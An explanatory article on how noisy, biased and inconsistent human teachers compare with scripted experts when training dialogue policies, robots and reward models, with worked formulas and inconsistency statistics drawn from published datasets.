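# Learning from noisy and inconsistent human teachers, compared with rule-based experts

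## What is learned from a human teacher, and what is a scripted expert?

A machine can learn a task from a teacher, who supplies a training signal in the form of examples of the task or judgements about how well the machine is doing it. The machine learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action in each situation. The teacher may be a person or a scripted expert, a program that acts or judges by rules an engineer wrote beforehand. Both produce data in the same format, so the same algorithm can usually learn from either.

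Researchers often develop a method using a scripted expert but intend it for human teachers. In *Graph Neural Network Policies and Imitation Learning for Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues (2022) taught a booking assistant with a hand-written program and explained in a footnote that they expected a human expert to teach it in deployment. Whether this substitution is harmless depends on how people teach and what the learner takes from them.

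### Demonstrations, preferences and approval

The most familiar way to teach a machine is to do the task while it records. Each recorded step pairs the situation the person faced with the action they took. Behaviour cloning turns these demonstrations into a policy by supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. In a restaurant dialogue, the situation is a summary of the conversation so far, and the action is a dialogue act, a short code for what to say next. *Few-Shot Structured Policy Learning for Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Dialogues* (Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues, 2023) gives REQUEST(food) and INFORM(address) as examples. The policy assigns a probability to every available act, and training lowers a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's choice. When the teacher asks about food, the loss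 is 0.69 if the policy gave REQUEST(food) a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9.

Cloning has weaknesses even when the teacher is careful. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that a collection of dialogues may leave many situations uncovered, and that cloning ignores how an action affects the rest of the conversation. Cloning also requires a person who can do the task, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) adds that imitation alone cannot take a learner much beyond human performance.

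Judging is easier than doing, and a preference label asks only for judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game in progress. The contractor picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declared them impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The labels then train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

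P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two clips, each summed over the length of the clip. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. If the rewards are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.050), or about 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

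Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train a policy. The learner tries actions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored higher. In Christiano and colleagues' work, people kept labelling clips of the learner's latest behaviour while the policy and the reward model trained. Using a reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, but people had to comment on less than 1% of the learner's interactions because the reward model scored the rest.

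The formula allows for only one kind of human error. It predicts that people will often pick the worse clip when two clips are close and hardly ever when they are far apart. Some versions, including those in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), multiply the gap by a rationality factor β. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher stops making mistakes. But a slip of the finger is as likely in an easy comparison as in a hard one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With a gap of 3, the predicted chance of picking the better clip is then 0.9 × 95% + 5%, or about 91%, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

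A person can also watch the learner and signal approval or disapproval of single actions. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to predict the person's reaction to each possible action, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Because people react late, the method credits each reaction to what the learner did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which does not predict reactions, approval raises the probability of the action just taken and disapproval lowers it.

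The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes Advise, an even simpler method that counts verdicts. It assumes each verdict of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" verdicts on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the policy weights that action by C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C at 0.8, the weight is 80% when Δ is 1 and 94% when Δ is 2.

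A designer can combine these signals. Ibarz and colleagues first trained their game-playing agents by cloning, then improved them with preference labels. Metz and colleagues worked with six types of feedback, adding ratings from 1 to 10, corrections of a flawed attempt, and judgements about whole classes of situation.

### Two scripted experts

In a task-oriented dialogue system, such as one that finds hotels and books trains, the dialogue manager decides what the system does next. *ConvLab-2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an open-source toolkit for building such systems, divides the work among several components. One translates the user's words into dialogue acts, and another updates the belief state, a record of the user's constraints and requests. The dialogue policy uses the belief state to choose the system's next act, which a further component turns into a sentence. The toolkit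 includes a rule-based policy. Designers have traditionally written such rules as decision trees, which according to Casanueva and colleagues do not scale to larger domains and handle misheard input poorly.

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, describe a typical user goal of finding a restaurant that serves Japanese food in the centre of the city and getting its address and phone number. A simple script might ask for the cuisine or the area if either is missing from the belief state, and search the database once it has both. If there is a match, the script offers it to the user. Otherwise, it asks the user to relax a constraint. When the user accepts a restaurant, the script gives the address and phone number.

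To get demonstrations from the script, researchers run it with a user simulator, a program that takes the human user's place, and record each act the script outputs. The 2023 study by Cordier and colleagues obtained its scripted demonstrations this way. Its human demonstrations came from MultiWOZ, a collection of nearly 10,000 written conversations between people.

Games and simulators allow a simpler kind of script, because a program there already keeps the score. An oracle labeller takes two clips, adds up the reward in each and prefers the higher total. If clip A earned 30 points and clip B earned 29, it picks A, at once and every time, where a person might well hesitate. In the Bradley-Terry formula this is a teacher with infinite β. Two clips from an Atari game often both earn nothing, and in that case the oracle that Christiano and colleagues used reported a tie. (Lee and colleagues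 also wrote scripted teachers that make mistakes on purpose.)

Preference learning is useful for tasks where nobody can write down the reward function, but an oracle needs that function to answer queries. Experiments with oracles therefore use tasks whose reward function the researchers already know. The researchers hide it from the learner, use it to answer the learner's queries, and use it again to grade the result. This makes measurement clean, but it limits the experiments to tasks that did not need a human teacher.

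Researchers use scripts mostly for practical reasons. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison. At that pace, the 6,800 labels in Ibarz and colleagues' fullest labelling schedule would take one person roughly six to nine hours for a single training run. Ibarz and colleagues had nine games and ran each experiment three times, so one set-up on that schedule would have taken about 150 to 255 hours. They used an oracle for most of the labelling. Lee and colleagues likewise judged real human input too slow for evaluating algorithms, and Metz and colleagues cite scale and reproducibility.

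Repeatability may be as important a reason as money to use a scripted teacher, which can apply identical rules to two competing algorithms. Human teachers can't guarantee that consistency. Casanueva and colleagues say that mood and tiredness alter users' behaviour and are very hard to control. They were referring to people who converse with a dialogue system during training and testing, but people who label clips for five hours also get tired.

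### Three clerks take a booking

Human data can differ from a script in ways that look alike when recorded but have quite different consequences. Suppose a restaurant booking service records its clerks to train a model to imitate them. For each caller, the clerk has to settle the cuisine, the area, the day and the number of guests.

Ines knows the job, but in about one call in ten she mistypes the day or the hour. These errors are random noise because they follow no pattern. Given enough of her calls, right entries outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one in every type of situation, so a policy that takes the most frequent action will be right even where she was wrong.

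Tomas never mistypes, but he does not ask how many people are coming, and he books for two unless the caller mentions the number. His error is systematic, meaning that his mistakes lean the same way in similar cases. The noise rate, usually written ε, is the share of labels that are the opposite of what the teacher, or some reference standard, would consider correct. If nine in ten callers who don't mention the number want a table for two, Tomas gets one in ten of those bookings wrong. Applied to those bookings, his ε is 0.1, the same as that of Ines, so the noise rate does not distinguish the two clerks. More recordings can remove the errors from the policy cloned from Ines, but they only teach Tomas's habit more firmly.

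Ruth makes no mistakes. Some days she asks about the cuisine first and some days about the area, and when a caller is in a hurry she proposes a restaurant straight away and waits for objections. Her records, like those of Ines, show different actions in the same situation, but Ruth's differences are strategy variability, not errors to correct. A learner still needs more examples from her than from a colleague who always asks in the same order.

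Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which is the kind of noise Ines produces. MacGlashan and colleagues found a pattern closer to Tomas's when they asked people to train a virtual dog. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly in earlier rounds and −10.8 if it had behaved well. They seem to have rewarded improvement. The researchers consider this a sensible way to teach, and it does harm only when an algorithm treats each reaction as a rating of the action alone. So whether a consistent bias counts as an error depends partly on what the designer assumed the feedback meant.

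In 2023, Cordier and colleagues compared policies learned from human demonstrations with policies learned from scripted ones, and those learned from people succeeded less often. They suggested that this was either because human strategies vary, as in Ruth's case, or because the automatic evaluator suited scripted dialogues better, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the teachers. Neither explanation involves anyone making a mistake, but the success rate alone can't distinguish these causes from error. The two questions are therefore how much performance a learned system loses when a person replaces the script, and how much of that loss is due to noise.

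## Why is human data less regular than scripted data?

A scripted expert uses a fixed list of inputs, so it responds the same way to the same situation unless the programmer adds randomness. People make mistakes, and they also use information that isn't recorded, such as what they saw the learner do a minute ago or how sure they are of their grip on an object. Mistakes and unrecorded information make human data look irregular, and most datasets are affected by both.

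### Conversations and their labels

The MultiWOZ corpus is a good example of irregular human data because several teams have rechecked it. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, 2018) describes a collection process that used only crowd workers, not professional annotators. Two workers held each conversation. One played a tourist with a written goal, such as booking a hotel and a taxi to it, and the other, called the wizard, played the clerk. After each message from the tourist, the wizard updated the belief state using drop-down menus and free typing, looked at the matching database entries and wrote a reply. Workers labelled the system's dialogue acts in a separate task.

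A wizard often had several good replies to choose from. Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019), in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, give the example of a tourist who wants a moderately priced four-star hotel with parking and wifi, when nine hotels match. The usual reply is to ask for another constraint, such as the area, but some wizards recommended a hotel straight away. Scripted data lacks this strategy variability because a script always takes the same branch when nine hotels match.

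Tourists were also brief. They asked for a taxi back to "the hotel", or for a restaurant in the same area as the swimming pool, and left the wizard to find the details earlier in the conversation. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) marks such references in about a fifth of the dialogues. Other remarks can reasonably be read in two ways. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) quotes a tourist who said that "the hotel does not need to have internet though", which could mean that the tourist wants no internet or has no preference. Annotators who each guess at such cases add random noise, or systematic error if most of them make the same wrong guess. A script avoids the problem when it trains with a user simulator that sends dialogue acts instead of sentences.

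Human annotators also make mistakes. Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, had workers re-annotate the corpus, which changed over 32% of the belief-state annotations, across 40% of the turns. Wizards had entered "Thursday" as a departure time, typed "cent" for "centre", and recorded a request for Turkish food a turn late. Yet about 98% of the individual slot values stayed the same. Both figures can be true because a belief state has 37 slots, most of them empty, and one wrong slot makes the whole state wrong. If each slot independently had a 2% chance of error, about half of all states would contain at least one error.

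The first round of corrections, version 2.1, still left many errors. In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) fixed errors in a further 17.3% of utterances. In 948 dialogues they found values that nobody had yet mentioned, some of which the wizard had apparently copied from the database. Ye and colleagues also started from version 2.1 and spent a month going through the 2,000 dialogues used for validation and testing. They changed the state in 41% of turns and 66% of dialogues.

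Labels on dialogue acts matter even more for a policy trained by behaviour cloning, because it learns to reproduce them. Han and colleagues labelled 100 dialogues by hand as a standard. Measured against it, 69% of turns had entirely correct act labels before their corrections and 76% did afterwards. If minor slots are ignored, the figures are 77% and 87%. One label recorded four people staying two nights when the tourist wanted a room for two people for four nights. A script has no separate labelling step, because it outputs the act as code that goes directly into the record.

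Some of these corrections replaced one convention with another. Zang and colleagues noticed that some workers recorded every value the tourist agreed to, while others recorded only what the tourist had asked for. Even if each worker were consistent, the corpus would still contain two labels for the same situation. The correctors also disagreed with each other. Suppose the clerk mentions that a museum is in the centre, and the tourist says it sounds good and asks for the phone number. Ye and colleagues delete "centre" from the state, but the rule that Han and colleagues adopted would keep it, because it carries over whatever the clerk says about a single recommended place. The 41% is therefore a rate of change, not the noise rate ε.

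The inconsistency was large enough to distort measurements of model accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained eight models to track the belief state, using the uncorrected training conversations, and scored them against the old and new test labels. Every model scored higher on the new labels, by 5 to 17 percentage points, and the best one rose from 56% to 74%. Much of the apparent model error came from mistakes in the old test labels. Cleaning doesn't always raise scores, though. All five models that Eric and colleagues tested did slightly worse on version 2.1 than on the original, possibly because the corrected labels used "don't care" more often and it was hard to predict.

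Mistakes and valid alternatives are hard to tell apart in the same dataset. Zhang, Ou and Yu gathered the different acts that wizards had chosen in the same situation and trained their model to treat them as valid answers. Human judges rated 63% of its replies as good, up from 56.5%, but the share they rated invalid also rose, from 6.1% to 9.9%. The researchers suspect that some of the alternatives were labelling errors.

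### Forty people and an ice cream

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, set up a robot arm in a university lobby and recruited 40 passers-by unfamiliar with robots. Participants had to steer the arm with a game controller to pick up a jar of topping from a shelf and pour it onto an ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes to practise and then a single attempt.

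Of the 40, 34 succeeded, by a wide variety of routes. The routes varied partly because there were four toppings in four different places, but people also handled the jar differently. Fourteen shook it slightly after picking it up, and 17 poured out a little before pouring the rest. When a program compares these recordings with the shortest path, the extra movements look like those of a shaky hand. The researchers think people shook the jar to check that the gripper held it firmly, and poured a little first to check that the jar was above the ice cream. One person found that the grip was wrong for pouring, returned the arm to its starting position, started over and succeeded.

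People shook the jar just after gripping it, which makes sense for someone who can't feel what the gripper is holding. These tests are a form of strategy variability. A scripted arm in a simulator has no reason to check, because it can usually read the jar's exact position from the program. Engineers sometimes imitate human demonstrations by adding random errors to perfect ones, but Yu and colleagues argue that this is a poor approximation. Random errors would shake the jar at any moment, rather than only when a person would have something to learn from it.

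The failures look more like random noise. Three people dropped the jar on the way to the ice cream, and two didn't grip it properly. But they had three minutes of practice, so lack of skill probably contributed, and a beginner's errors may well be biased in one direction.

### Judging a learner by what it did before

In the examples so far, the irregularity came from how people did a task or recorded it. When people give feedback, it also depends on their view of the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues isolated this effect in a virtual-dog experiment by showing everyone the same action after different histories.

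Online workers trained a dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each worker watched three runs and rated every step from −50 to 50. In the first two runs the dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third run, which was the same for everyone.

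| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The step earned praise from people who had seen a bad dog and blame from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, which measures an action against the learner's current habits:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

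Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of simply carrying on as usual. Suppose the detour is worth 6. If the dog's usual behaviour is worth 4, the detour has an advantage of 2 and deserves praise. If its usual behaviour is worth 8, the advantage is −2. If the dog always takes the detour, the advantage is zero, which could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as the learner improved. (They may also have been tired.)

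The results fit this formula only roughly. It predicts a rating near zero for the alright dog and the harshest rating for the good dog, but the alright dog got the lowest mean. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that history can reverse the sign of the feedback but doesn't establish the exact rule. Ratings also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points. Random noise may account for some of that spread, but the shift between the groups is systematic. An oracle labeller would not show this shift, because it would add up the same rewards whatever the dog had done before.

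Expectations about the future can have a similar effect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can reach its destination quickly along a cliff edge or slowly by a safer road. The fast route is better for a perfect driver, but a labeller who expects the car to make mistakes may prefer the slow one. Their preference model also uses the advantage, calculated for the policy the labeller believes the car will follow.

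One experiment used driving-simulator videos to test whether what people watch beforehand affects their preferences. One group first watched a car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely, a second watched a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. The group that saw the crashes preferred caution more than the group that saw the safe car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes would be the more cautious about 65% of the time, excluding ties.

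This evidence is fairly limited. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after attention checks had removed many participants, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. But the study shows that a video of how the car drives can systematically shift later preference labels in one direction. An oracle labeller has no beliefs about how the car drives and ignores what it might do after the clip ends.

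A labeller's mistaken beliefs about an agent can affect what the agent learns to do. In a small grid world with simulated labellers, Dandekar and colleagues trained a fully reliable agent on preferences from a labeller who correctly assumed it was reliable, and it earned an average return of 7.92. When the labeller wrongly assumed that 10% of the agent's moves would be random, the return fell to 3.49. However, for an agent that did move at random 10% of the time, labels based on the false belief that it had perfect control worked better than labels based on the correct belief.

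### Tired, puzzled or undecided labellers

In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list further sources of irregularity in preference labels. Much of the evidence comes from survey research, and they knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement learning.

People's answers change over a long labelling session, while a script applies the same rule throughout. Fatigue makes people careless, and some start giving the same answer regardless of the question. If the questions come in random order, the resulting errors are spread evenly and behave much like random noise. But in preference training, the questions are often about the learner's latest behaviour, so labellers judge its most advanced attempts at the end of the session, when they are most tired. Experience has the opposite effect, because labellers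 learn the task as they go.

Misunderstanding is more likely to be systematic, because people who read the same unclear instructions tend to misread them in the same way. Yu and colleagues showed online workers a robot that dropped the cup at the start of a tea-making task and carried on anyway. Workers who rated its performance from 0 to 100 gave an average of 91 at the last step, close to the 95 they gave a flawless performance. Other workers estimated how much of the task was complete and gave 23. The first group had probably judged the latest movements and the second the whole task. A programmer has to choose which of these to measure before a script can produce any label.

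Labellers also differ in expertise. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for one task themselves and used contractors for others, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. A novice may judge well on average but inconsistently, which is noise, or may miss the same kind of fault every time, which is systematic error.

When two clips are both good or both bad, people have little basis for choosing between them, so their choices vary, while a scripted oracle's stay consistent. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for such near-ties.

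Sometimes a person has no preference until someone asks for one. Dandekar and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic on preferences that people form while answering, so the wording of the question or the order of the options can decide the answer. Suppose an undecided labeller tends to pick the clip on the left. This habit adds noise if the software places the clips at random, but it creates a systematic error in the newer policy's favour if the software always puts that policy's clip on the left. An oracle's reward function is fixed in advance, so placement doesn't affect its answers.

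### Which of these would more data cure?

More data works best against independent slips, such as "cent" or a dropped jar, because they average out, as the typing errors of Ines, the booking clerk, did. Inconsistent answers to near-ties also average out, and they do little harm in the meantime because the two options are almost equally good.

Collecting more data only partly addresses strategy variability. A larger corpus contains more examples of each valid approach, but the proportions stay the same. If seven wizards in ten ask for the area and three recommend a hotel, a policy that takes the most frequent act will always ask and never recommend, even after training on a million conversations. This is harmless if asking is fine in that situation.

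Collecting more data in the same way does not remove systematic errors. A thousand more ratings of the virtual dog would give a more precise estimate of the same shift, and a thousand more labellers who had watched the same crashes would be biased in the same direction. To correct these errors, the designer needs different information, such as a record of what the learner did before each rating, or a written rule about which values belong in the belief state. With fatigue, the effect of extra labels depends on how they are collected. Longer sessions add more tired answers, while more people working shorter sessions reduce the share of tired answers.

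## How is a teacher's inconsistency measured, and how large is it?

To count a teacher's mistakes, a designer needs the right answer to every item. Preferences usually have no answer key, because the teacher's judgement is what the designer wants to learn. Researchers instead compare a teacher's answers with other people's, with the teacher's own earlier answers, with the right answers to a few obvious items, or with a trained model's predictions. These comparisons measure different things, which is one reason estimates of the noise in preference data range from under 2% to almost 50%.

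### Agreement between people

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Some of it is luck. If two people each prefer the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree on about 50% of pairs even if both were tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two people labelled independently but kept their own proportions of each label. If both people split their labels evenly between two options, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observed agreement of 80% then gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

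The correction for chance is large when one label dominates. If both people prefer the left-hand answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is already 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a κ of −0.11. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether the user's request in each of 400 situations was answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, yet κ is about −0.01. On another question both said yes all 400 times, which leaves κ undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A low κ may therefore mean only that there were few cases to disagree about.

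Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labellers, who need not be the same people for every item. For each item, it calculates the share of pairs of labellers who agree. If five people split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. p_o is the average of these shares over all items, and p_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of the labels. If every item splits four to one and both labels are equally common overall, κ is only 0.2, although every item has a clear majority. For rating scales, or when people skip items, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which can count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 1 versus 2.

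In *TaP* (2025), several people chose the better of two answers to each of 300 prompts or called a tie. They agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, more than the 60% to 75% that the paper cites for comparison. If all three options were equally common, that would be a κ of about 0.7. Figures for ratings can be much higher. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between the ratings that nine people gave to 300 answers. But a correlation can be high because some answers are far better than others, and people giving preference labels often compare two answers of similar quality.

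Averages over many people are also more consistent than individual people's judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies how people want advertisements placed in chatbot answers, repeatedly split their judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.966 or 0.975, depending on whether the advertisement carried a label, so another sample of judgments would give much the same overall preferences. These figures don't measure how often individual judgments are wrong.

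### Asking the same person twice

Test-retest consistency is how often one person gives the same label when shown the same item again. Under simple assumptions it converts to a noise rate. Suppose the person really prefers one of two answers, reports the opposite with probability ε, and makes these slips independently on each occasion. The two labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

self-agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

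When ε is 10%, self-agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Conversely, if self-agreement is a, then ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2, so self-agreement of 82% gives ε = (1 − 0.8) / 2, or 10%. The mismatch rate, 18%, is larger than ε because a slip on either occasion alone produces a mismatch.

The conversion fails when people repeat their mistakes. Tomas, the clerk who books for two unless the caller mentions a number, would make the same entry every time, so his self-agreement is 100% and the formula gives an ε of zero, even though one in ten of those bookings is wrong. People who remember their first answer also look more consistent than they are.

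Real ties have the opposite effect. If a person has no preference in 36% of pairs and picks at random in those, but makes no errors on the rest, self-agreement is 64% plus half of 36%, which is again 82%. The formula then gives an error rate of 10%, although no labels are reversed. People who change their minds between sessions, perhaps because they have learned the task better, also create mismatches without misreporting anything.

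The formula has a second solution, because a person who is wrong 90% of the time also agrees with themselves 82% of the time. Researchers can distinguish this person from one who is right 90% of the time by using control items, whose answers they know beforehand. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two answers were and included some identical pairs as controls. With two options, a person who guesses still passes half the control items, so a failure rate of 5% suggests guessing on about 10% of them, the share that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Control items have to be easy, however, so they mostly test attention and can't show how well someone judges a hard case.

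A consistent teacher can still be inaccurate. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people annotated sections of 50 research papers twice. A language model reproduced its own annotations more closely than the people reproduced theirs, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make the model's annotations more accurate.

### Ten people, three days later

Preference datasets rarely include repeated judgments of the same question by the same person, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected some. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer used stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

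| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Self-agreement | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column applies the formula above to the study's figures. The result is probably too high, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a mismatch but isn't a reversal.

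The sample is very small, with 75 judgements from ten people. If the judgements were independent, the 95% range for overall self-agreement would be about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 12% to 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because so few people supplied the data. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the direction the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

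Even so, about a quarter of the strong preferences did not recur, which is striking because these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

When the researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences, it predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which they describe as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%. A model could score higher than that figure, because it comes from comparing two noisy labels, whereas a model's prediction is compared with only one. If ε is 15%, a model that always predicted participants' true preferences would match about 85% of the labels.

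### Do similar prompts deserve similar scores?

In a much larger study, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in data that other teams had collected. They argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a preference at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training of language models.) They analysed PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both use a scale of about 100 points.

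A program converted each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two prompts that the same person had dealt with counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. The pair counted as inconsistent if the person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points. The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

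By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The pooled rate in PluriHarms was similar, at 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%. For PRISM, the paper's main table gives a pooled rate of 20% (136 of 683 pairs), but an appendix with the same thresholds gives 55% (24,138 of 43,933). The median annotator's 56.4% fits the appendix figure better.

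The PRISM rates depend on a doubtful comparison, because people scored the answers and not the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other pairs, the answers differed and may well have deserved different scores. The larger count seems to have the same problem. Its rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.6 or 1, so scores didn't become more alike as the prompts did.

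Ghafouri and colleagues also required that the same model had written both answers, which left 44 clear test-retest failures, with scores 35 points apart on average. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. From their own reading of each case, the researchers judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled view. The 44 cases can't be used to calculate a noise rate, because the analysis left out exact repeats that received similar scores.

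The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers considered equivalent. In one of the other four pairs, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps, so a careful person might score them differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These pairs give a better estimate of inconsistency than the 36% figure, though three pairs are a small sample.

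One of those pairs shows random noise, and another shows systematic error. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and cancelled out in the averages. Two requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7. If the requests are equivalent, the wording shifted the group's scores in one direction.

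Ghafouri and colleagues tested how removing the least consistent annotators affects harm labels. They used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio, which divides the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for a random selection of prompts that the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within a theme were as scattered as scores for unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

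The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only 6.6 points if both halves rated equally often. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time and set the cut-off at 50 points. Compared with the full group, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts for these counts, so the 18.6% is hard to check.

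The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. Themes contain both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who distinguishes between them will have more scattered scores than one who calls every prompt in the theme harmful. Harm labels evidently depend on whose ratings count, but the removed ratings weren't necessarily the noisier ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering on this ratio would improve a reward model.

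They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator in future datasets. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators by consistency. With 20 repeats, a person whose true self-agreement is 82% will usually match their earlier answer between 13 and 19 times, so the ε estimated from those matches could range from 3% to 23%.

### Labels that a trained model disputes

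When no item has been labelled twice, researchers can estimate label noise by comparing the labels with a trained model's predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did this for five public datasets with a program called Cleanlab. This kind of program trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags items where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. The estimated noise ratio is the share of flagged items.

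| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

A flag shows that the model and the label disagree, and either could be wrong, so the 38.97% for HH-RLHF is not the rate at which people chose the wrong answer. If people were wrong that often, two independent labels of the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, well below the 60% to 75% cited in *TaP*.

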